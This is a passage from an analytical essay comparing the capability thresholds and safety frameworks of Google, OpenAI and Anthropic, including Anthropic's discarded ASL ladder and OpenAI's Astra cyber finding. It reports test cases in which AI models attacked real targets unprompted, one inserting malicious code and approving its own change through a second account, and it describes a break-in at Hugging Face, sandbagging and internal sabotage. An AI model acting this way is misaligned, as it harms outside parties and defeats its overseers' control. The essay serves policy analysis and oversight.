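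The reasons for keeping those three separate have more to do with testing and user-facing safeguards. A test of laboratory knowledge shows little about hacking ability, and a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop someone from writing malicious software. The kind of evidence available can also differ. In its misuse tests, Google allows for the possibility that attackers will put more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than its own testers do. It does not expect outsiders to work harder than Google at using AI for AI research, so for that domain it can also look at how much its own research has sped up.

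Domains also differ in where harm could happen. Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. In the AI research domain, it also requires safeguards for high-risk uses inside the company, where a model might act on goals its developers never intended.

OpenAI's thresholds follow a similar pattern. At its lower level, "High", all three of its categories require the same standard of security. Biology and cyberattack also require safeguards against misuse before release, but AI self-improvement doesn't. Only cyberattack requires safeguards against the model itself when OpenAI uses that model widely in-house, because a model that is good at hacking could get around OpenAI's restrictions and monitoring, leaving the company unable to track the model's other risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that this makes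 the cyber threshold especially important and expresses concern about where OpenAI has set it.

At OpenAI's upper level, "Critical", the 2025 policy requires the same response in all three categories. The company must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The separate Critical thresholds still help OpenAI to recognise different dangers.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

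Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons because it has two kinds of attacker in mind. The first threshold concerns people with basic technical training who want to make an existing weapon. The second concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, and wants to create a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses the second threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

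The safeguards depend on the attacker. Anthropic plans to use at least its existing protections in both cases, but to cover a wider range of topics for new weapons. It also recommends that the whole industry protect models that cross the higher threshold to roughly RAND's security level 4, because a well-funded, patient team is much harder to keep out.

Anthropic's third threshold concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and it depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act independently and avoid detection. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access.

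The last threshold is for automated research, and Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the usual yearly gain is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, the doubled pace would yield the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year.

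OpenAI defines a similar danger differently in its Critical threshold for self-improvement. A model crosses the threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach different conclusions about whether their models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research.

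### How many thresholds there are

The three policies have fifteen capability thresholds between them. OpenAI publishes a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has three tiers for each of three domains. It covers California's law and summarises the framework OpenAI uses to follow the EU's Code of Practice.

| Document | Domains with thresholds | Thresholds or tiers | Other items |
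|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | 5 | 2 tracked levels for lesser harms |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | biology and chemistry, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | 6 | 5 research categories with no levels |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | 4 | none |
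| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control | 9 | manipulation, with no tiers yet |

The newest version on Anthropic's policy page is 3.4, from July 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 plans to revise it.

OpenAI's legal document has nine tiers, compared with the company's six thresholds, but most of the difference comes from numbering. Tier 1 for cyberattack includes help no better than public resources, and tier 1 for CBRN starts at a minimal advantage over a search engine. Tiers 2 and 3 in both domains are worded almost the same as the High and Critical thresholds. Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, is a broader domain than self-improvement, and OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

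According to the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, companies that follow the EU code must consider at least four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Each risk needs at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a company needs at least four tiers in total. A company may also find additional risks, and can use another standard for any that tiers don't suit.

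OpenAI's public document has no tier for manipulation, although the code calls for one. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The full framework a company sends to the EU's AI Office can contain more than the public summary, so the missing tier doesn't prove that OpenAI has departed from the code.

Safety policies separate abilities by domain, but they distinguish fewer degrees of ability within each domain than AGI scales do overall. Each policy has four to six thresholds, about as many as an AGI scale has levels, but no more than two in any one domain. Google labels all five of its critical thresholds "level 1" and has not yet defined a level 2 for any of them.

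### Whether thresholds multiply

The number of thresholds has not consistently grown as developers have learned more about the risks, though it should have if each combination of harm, actor and safeguard deserved its own threshold.

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It had four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) with four levels of risk in each (low, medium, high and critical), or sixteen levels in total. The 2025 version has six thresholds, but most of the apparent cut came from removing low and medium. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that high and critical were the levels that triggered a response in both versions. Counting only those levels, the number fell from eight to six.

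In the same revision, OpenAI expanded its list of topics from four to eight. It split model autonomy into three, keeping thresholds for self-improvement and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a new list of research categories. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list too, separating them from biological and chemical ones. It added two dangers that could undermine its other protections: sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on safety tests than in real use, and interference with safeguards. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its topics. Although it covered more topics, it reduced the number of thresholds that trigger a response, which fits the promise in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most.

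Anthropic has both added and removed thresholds. In October 2024 it added one for AI research and stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes and divided AI research into two levels. The 2026 rewrite of its policy has a single threshold for automated research again, although Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured ones.

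In version 3.1, Google also merged misalignment, previously a separate exploratory domain, with AI research. It added the two tracked levels, which cover harms that are significant but not severe.

Developers tend to divide risks more finely as they study them, but they don't give every new division its own threshold. The clearest example is OpenAI's revision, which split one category into three but set thresholds for only one of them.

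### What keeps the number down

Testing models against each threshold takes time. Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its most recent round had finished three days late. It also extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. OpenAI now releases models more often, so it relies on tests it can run quickly and checks them with occasional deeper studies. To save effort, Google uses general benchmarks to help decide whether an updated model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

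More thresholds also mean more false alarms. Suppose each assessment has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding that a harmless model has crossed a threshold, and the errors are independent. A developer with six thresholds would have a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm per model, and with twelve the chance would be 46 percent. The developer could make each test harder to trigger, but it would miss more real dangers.

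Some risks also lack a convincing account of how the harm would happen. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had originally included autonomous replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that the abilities it had first considered didn't justify stronger safeguards. Google keeps its manipulation threshold but calls it exploratory and says further research may change it substantially.

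OpenAI has turned these concerns into a formal rule. It gives a category thresholds only if the risk passes all five of these tests:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm would reach the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
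4. *Net new*: people couldn't already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the damage is immediate, or becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

A risk that fails any one test gets no threshold, even if it clearly meets the others. Nuclear weapons, for example, are plainly a severe risk, but OpenAI explains in its legal framework that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study how AI might help build them. It adds that would-be builders also face physical barriers, such as obtaining nuclear material. OpenAI therefore keeps nuclear weapons as a research category and plans to consult the US government about them.

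Persuasion probably fails the fifth test, since an influence campaign takes time and its targets can respond. This is an inference from the rule, not OpenAI's stated reason. Google accepts much the same facts about manipulation but keeps the threshold, using the slower harm as a reason for moderate security. The two policies therefore differ more over which harms deserve a formal trigger than over how persuasion works.

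The measurability test excludes risks that are hard to test for, but these aren't necessarily smaller than the others. OpenAI lists sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during safety tests, as a research category, even though sandbagging could make every other threshold unreliable. OpenAI still attaches some duties to research categories. If it finds sandbagging, for instance, it must either find a way to overcome it or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

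A threshold can also become harder to measure after a company has written it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than it wanted. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. Finer thresholds for AI research would have been little use when testers could not tell one strong model from another.

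### Risks outside the list

Anthropic's four thresholds don't include cyberattack, which both Google and OpenAI cover. Anthropic also left it out of the 2024 version of its policy, where it wrote only that cyber capabilities "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

Anthropic's current policy explains in general why its list is short, but not specifically why cyberattack is missing. The company wants the document to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, which it defines as threats to human existence or to the basic stability of global systems. Separate documents cover legal requirements that go further. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, thezvi (2026) calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattack isn't catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal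 with it in practice.

The August report is strong evidence for that view. It has no chapter or risk rating for cyberattack, yet rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, identifies cyberattack as the biggest cause of change in the document. Cyberattack affected Anthropic's misalignment rating, its monitoring, its protection of model weights and its plans for keeping customer data.

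Much of this followed from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing the usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, models took action against real targets without being told to. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because of this test.

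Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI therefore applied to a danger for which the company had no domain. A cyber threshold wouldn't necessarily have done better. Google's covers help to human attackers, and its safeguards become mandatory only when Google releases a model outside the company, so it might not apply to a model that attacks someone during a test.

Anthropic has also addressed cyberattack risk in practice. The blogger reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of the model's offensive cyber skills, and released a version with the same weights and broader classifiers to everyone else. The company's tiered framework for California's law covers cyberattacks, and its June policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026) lists offensive cyber operations among four risks that developers should have to test for.

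Anthropic's main policy makes no advance commitment about cyberattack. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises the advantage of such commitments in its account of the EU code. Under the code, companies may choose how much risk they accept, but they have to choose beforehand, so they can't relax the standard when a release is due. Anthropic did restrict Mythos 5, but the four thresholds in its main policy would not have required it to do so on the basis of cyber skill alone.

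Adding domains does not solve the whole problem, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. It already had two cyber thresholds and was considering whether its Astra model had reached the higher one. But it also had a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, after which it paused many research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run that used tools.

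For any model at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. This rule depends on a model's overall capability, regardless of the risk domain.

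## What happened when one ladder governed safeguards

Nearly all the safeguards in Anthropic's first safety policy, like OpenAI's monitoring rule, applied regardless of the risk domain. From September 2023, the company used a single ladder, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to set protections against several dangers. It dismantled the ladder over the next two and a half years.

### The ladder of 2023

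Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories that work with more dangerous pathogens have to meet a stricter set of requirements. Anthropic wanted the requirements for AI models to become stricter in the same way as the models became more dangerous.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | nothing that could lead to catastrophe, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 | none |
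| ASL-2 | shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2 and its rivals in 2023) | basic security, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | security that keeps out most criminals and terrorists, intensive expert testing, automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | undefined | undefined |

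The safeguards were cumulative, so a model at ASL-3 also needed all the ASL-2 safeguards. Safeguards consisted of containment measures for the dangers of merely possessing a model, such as theft of its weights, and deployment measures for the dangers of people using it. Anthropic had to have the containment measures for a level ready before training a model at that level.

A model could reach ASL-3 by making a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or by passing half of a set of tests of its ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A model that qualified only through these tests would still have needed the deployment measures, which dealt largely with misuse in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattack.

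Anthropic left the higher levels undefined at first, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before its first ASL-4 model, and so on. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It recognised that the higher levels would be harder to write than the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, because nobody had yet built the AI systems in question.

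The comparison with laboratories has another weakness, which Anthropic didn't discuss. Nearly all of a laboratory's precautions serve one purpose, keeping a pathogen from infecting the staff or getting out of the building. Sealed suits and airlocks that work for one pathogen generally work for another, so it makes sense to arrange the precautions in a single order from lax to strict. Many AI safeguards, however, work in only one risk domain.

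The name "ASL-3" was also ambiguous. Anthropic meant it mainly to refer to a set of safety measures, like a biosafety level, but found it "colloquially useful" to call a model an ASL-3 model if its abilities required those measures.

### How the ladder came apart

In October 2024 Anthropic redefined the levels to mean only sets of technical and operational measures. It described dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds, and linked each threshold to the safeguards it required. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it could now match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". It also split ASL-3 into a security standard and a deployment standard, and a threshold could require either one.

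The same revision made the safeguard requirements less detailed. The 2023 policy had called for at least many dozens of hours of expert testing on each dangerous topic, and for storing all of an ASL-3 model's inputs and outputs for 30 days. The 2024 policy described the results the safeguards had to achieve and left more of the methods open, so that Anthropic could adapt them as it learned.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. It wrote that keeping the promise would have added needless complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Once each domain had its own thresholds, "the next level" no longer had a clear meaning. A model that had crossed the first threshold for biological weapons might next cross a higher biology threshold or the first one for AI research. Anthropic promised instead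 to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The thresholds still had numbers, such as CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4, but each number now applied to only one domain.

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It said in its announcement that the deployment measures targeted specific kinds of misuse, above all CBRN weapons, while the security measures protected the model weights in general. The policy required the safeguards for any model that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold.

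Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite removed the ladder for future models. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, though it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, and the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic had found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". For most thresholds, Anthropic now asks a developer to make a strong argument that certain people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. The argument must address particular kinds of attacker, but the developer chooses most of the measures.

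The old names survive as labels for protections that already exist. Anthropic still promises to maintain its "ASL-3 protections" for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds. Its Risk Report of February 2026, the first in a series of regular assessments of all its models, distinguished "ASL-2 models" from "ASL-3 models". The 2023 habit of naming models after their safeguards had thus outlasted the definition. Commenting on the August 2026 report, thezvi says the security of Anthropic's model weights is still at ASL-3 and objects that this doesn't cover attacks by nation states.

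### Profiles that nobody can rank

Thresholds in separate domains don't by themselves sort models into levels. Suppose a policy sets one threshold each for biology, cyberattack and AI research. A model can then have any of eight profiles, depending on which thresholds it has crossed. One profile is plainly more dangerous than another if it includes all the same crossings and at least one more, so a model that has crossed the biology and cyberattack thresholds ranks above one that has crossed only the cyberattack threshold. But a model that has crossed only the biology threshold can't be ranked this way against one that has crossed only the cyberattack threshold, because each has a crossing the other lacks.

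The eight profiles form 28 pairs. This rule ranks 19 of them and leaves nine unranked:

- three pairs in which each model has crossed one threshold, such as biology against cyberattack
- three pairs in which each model has crossed two, such as biology and cyberattack against biology and AI research
- three pairs in which one model has crossed one threshold and the other has crossed the remaining two, such as cyberattack against biology and AI research

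A ladder has to assign every model a level. For each of the nine pairs, its designers must either place both models on one level, which hides the difference between them, or rank one higher for a reason other than which thresholds the models have crossed. Counting the thresholds each model has crossed gives four levels, from zero to three. This puts the biology-only model and the cyber-only model on the same level, and it ranks the cyber-only model below one that has crossed the biology and AI research thresholds, even though the higher-ranked model may be no use to a hacker.

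More domains make the problem worse. With four, the minimum under the EU code, there are 16 profiles and 120 pairs, and 55 of the pairs have no ranking.

A company could rank the dangers by the size of the harm, placing biology above cyber if it judged that a pandemic would be worse than any cyberattack. The ranking could help it choose which danger to work on first, but not how to protect a given model, because a safeguard against cyberattack isn't a milder version of a safeguard against biological weapons. If each level of the ladder also required the safeguards of the levels below it, a model that was dangerous only in biology would need the cyber protections as well.

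A single ladder loses nothing if every domain needs the same safeguards or every model crosses the thresholds in the same order. If that order were biology, then cyberattack, then AI research, only four of the eight profiles would occur, and they would form a ladder.

### What a single ladder costs

Suppose each of the three domains has one safeguard, and a model has crossed only the cyber threshold. A policy with separate thresholds gives it the cyber safeguard. A policy with one ladder needs a rule for moving up. If any crossing raises the level, the model gets all three safeguards when it needs one, and a filter may block answers to biologists' ordinary questions. If the model must cross two or all three thresholds to move up, it gets no safeguards, and hackers can use it freely.

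The table extends the comparison to all eight profiles, which need twelve safeguards between them.

| Rule | Safeguards for the cyber-only model | Unnecessary safeguards, all profiles | Missing safeguards, all profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ladder, any crossing | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Ladder, two crossings | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ladder, all three crossings | 0 | 0 | 9 |

These totals count each profile once, though some are surely more common than others. They also count an unnecessary safeguard and a missing one as equal mistakes, which few people would accept when the harm is catastrophic.

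In 2023 Anthropic chose a cautious rule under which any one danger was enough to raise a model's level. As a result, the required safeguards didn't always fit the danger. If a model had reached ASL-3 only by showing the signs of autonomy that Anthropic later dropped as a trigger, the company would have had to delay its release until it had built protections against quite different dangers.

Unnecessary safeguards can also distort a company's judgement. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's worry that very burdensome safeguards, or even a pause, gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Separate thresholds should weaken that incentive, though not remove it, because declaring one crossing doesn't trigger every safeguard.

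A single capability level would have hidden how unevenly Anthropic's recent models perform across domains. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it had released. It also found Fable 5.1 well below Anthropic's own researchers at AI research, and decided, with some uncertainty, to keep the same biological safeguards as for the previous version.

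Assigning levels to models also works poorly when a company releases one model in two forms, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and the more heavily filtered Fable 5. Both would have received the same level based on the model's abilities, but Anthropic released them with different protections.

### What a single ladder does well

One ladder would be easier to defend if models did cross the thresholds in a fixed order. This is plausible because training general models with more computing power and better methods tends to improve many abilities at once. Anthropic relied on something like this in 2023 when it scheduled its tests for every danger by one measure, a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

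Anthropic's models crossed, or came close to crossing, the first biology threshold before the one for AI research. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 still had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for being able to do an entry-level researcher's work. A single ladder could account for this gap of at least nine months by including a level for models that have crossed only the biology threshold. The ladder would fail if a later model, or another company's, crossed the thresholds in the opposite order.

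Developers can deliberately make capabilities advance unevenly. The August 2026 Risk Report revealed an internal model called Model 2, and thezvi compares its results with those of earlier models. On a test that asks models to find the cause of problems Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. But on a general index of capability, it was only about a month of normal progress ahead. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 the usual range of general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. Mythos 5 also came out after Mythos Preview, so a newer model can do worse on the research test even within one family. These results weaken the case for a fixed order of capabilities, though they come from one company and don't include biology.

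The argument from shared safeguards is stronger. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those that no threshold covers. Protecting the weights therefore helps in every domain, so a developer can reasonably use a single scale for weight security, as RAND does with its security levels.

The domains don't all need security against theft equally. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, and its explanation shows that theft matters differently in each threat model. For CBRN-3, the company feared that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, and thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on any question, than through theft. For AI R&D-4, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require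 theft. Sharing a safeguard across domains can justify a common minimum, and perhaps a ladder for security alone, but it doesn't justify tying biology filters to the same ladder.

A single name can also focus an organisation. Everyone at Anthropic working toward "ASL-3" knew what they had to finish before launch. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had wanted its policy to make safeguards a requirement for launching models, and that this had worked. It built increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, and some other companies adopted similar ones for biological weapons.

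It isn't clear how much of this success came from the ladder. A rule that no model ships until certain protections are ready could have had the same effect with a separate deadline for each domain, and the ASL-3 classifiers were aimed at chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep the pressure without the levels by publishing a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of deliberately difficult goals. The name "ASL-3" is still in use, which suggests that staff find it a convenient shorthand for a known set of protections.

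### The dispute over the 2026 rewrite

Critics of the 2026 policy mostly object to the loss of firm commitments, which is a separate change from dropping the ladder. From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for different domains and still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

In 2023, the promise had an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version added the exception for less careful rivals.

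They still think the promise mattered. Releasing a model without the required safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway. They also point out that Anthropic moved protection against theft by hostile states from its commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Under the new system, the company largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

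thezvi is concerned with the thresholds themselves. He expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses one, in a way that seems harmless, to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He accepts that a company must sometimes be able to loosen its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks the bar should be much higher, particularly when a release is waiting, and that companies should accept some real cost to honour a threshold they have come to think is mistaken.

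Anthropic has changed its thresholds often enough to make this a fair worry. It reworded the one for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. In the July change, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, an idea it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". The reason is sensible, but the change rules out one way of crossing the threshold. Anthropic does at least publish every change, so outsiders can follow them.

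Anthropic mainly argues that it can't control the overall danger alone. If it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that one company might have been unable to reach the higher safeguard levels. For example, it cites RAND's top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that level currently impossible and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the ladder by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. It also found pre-set capability levels more ambiguous than it had expected.

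Williams and Freund came to agree with much of this. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They still fear that other companies will cite Anthropic as a precedent for weakening their own policies, without matching its new reports.

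Outsiders can now check Anthropic's risk arguments, which is the easiest way to judge the change. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published original and updated versions of the review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

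Outsiders with enough access can test an argument, and may find more wrong with it than they would by ticking off a list of controls. Under the 2023 policy, missing controls meant a pause, but now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether an assessment is good enough, and nothing obliges them to halt a release after a bad review. The current policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has also removed important information from the public report. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request one at any time, but thezvi notes that it didn't do so for the August report.

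The August report is nonetheless the best evidence for Anthropic's side. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its biological weapons filters off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. thezvi explains that the traffic was labeled as internal use. These filters are central to the ASL-3 protections, so a named level with a list of controls hadn't prevented the gap or revealed it sooner. thezvi had doubted that Risk Reports would be worth much and now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed failures it had no obligation to disclose.

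Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good safety argument may still be very different from another's. It wants outside bodies, ideally backed by governments, to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

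## The tradeoff between being understood and settling what to do

Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A report that long has room to match every danger with its protections, but few people outside the field will read it, and nobody can convey it in a sentence. A label like "Competent AGI" is easy to repeat, but a developer can't work out from it which safeguards to build.

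*Communicability* is how well people outside the field can understand, remember and correctly repeat what a scale means. *Actionability* is how far a result on a scale settles what someone must do next. The case for keeping AGI scales and safety thresholds apart has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A wide audience can use only a few categories.
2. The right safeguard depends on the risk domain and on the people who might cause the harm.
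3. A scale with a few general levels can't carry information about domains and people.
4. So no single scale is best at both jobs.

The third premise follows mostly from counting. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is below High, at High or at Critical in each of three domains, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles. A five-level scale has to give some of these profiles the same rating, so models that need different safeguards will sometimes share a level. Separate thresholds for amateurs and well-funded teams, like Anthropic's, add more profiles.

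The first premise has weaker support because the questionnaire studies tested people giving ratings, not people reading them. It also limits only the number of categories, not how broad each one is. A newspaper reader can follow "this model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon" at least as easily as "this model is an Expert AGI". The conclusion therefore follows only if we also assume that a scale for a wide audience must have general levels.

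### How to measure the two qualities

A researcher could measure communicability by showing people a news story about a model's level and asking them a week later what kind of danger the level concerned, what the model could do, and what the company had to do about it. If each question has four possible answers, guessing would get 25 percent right, so a group that gets 55 percent right has a corrected score of (55 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.4. The researcher could then compare the scores for an AGI level and a cyber threshold that the same model had reached.

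A cheaper method is to study journalists, whose job includes repeating companies' statements to outsiders. The researcher compares each story with the original statement and counts how many of the facts the journalist kept.

To measure actionability, the researcher would, before the result came in, list the developer's options: carry on as before, continue under stricter controls, release the model with restrictions, release it to everyone, or stop. Several people would then read the policy separately and cross off the options that the result rules out. A result settles a lot if the readers cross off most of the options and agree on which ones.

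This test should count only what the written policy requires, because a company can always choose to do more. A policy's provisions also vary in strength. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts those in OpenAI's policy by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow a course of action.

### One model, two kinds of statement

OpenAI made both a threshold finding and an AGI claim about its GPT-6 Astra model within four weeks, so the two can be compared fairly directly.

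On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It was also moving tests into isolated environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening protection of its weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

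OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a cyber skill benchmark and, in expert-led tests, had found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software. In the same statement, OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough to release the model. It planned to give advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that ordinary paying customers would get a version that refuses advanced cyber tasks.

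OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

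| Event | What OpenAI did in response |
|---|---|
| July: OpenAI models break into Hugging Face's systems during a test | paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August: OpenAI can't rule out Critical cyber capability | paused Astra work that failed the new security requirements, isolated tests, widened monitoring |
| 1 September: OpenAI confirms Critical | restricted access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
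| 3 September: Brockman speaks of an "AGI era" | no new safeguard or restriction |

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is separate from the Astra finding and did not involve Astra. According to OpenAI, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, running with reduced restrictions. The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, but OpenAI attributes the pause to the break-in and the need to make its training systems more secure.

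OpenAI's earlier account had been less clear. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for its slowdown. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the slowdown the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and also explained that the policy required a pause at Critical. A reader could easily have concluded that the Critical finding caused the two-week pause. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August, and did not attribute that delay to a single cause.

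This distinction weakens the case for the thresholds. An accident, not a threshold, caused OpenAI's two-week training pause. The cyber threshold can explain only the steps specific to Astra, and OpenAI might have taken some of those after the accident anyway.

### How much the Critical finding settled

OpenAI's policy requires the company to halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a reader doing the crossing-off test would rule out both carrying on as before and releasing the model immediately.

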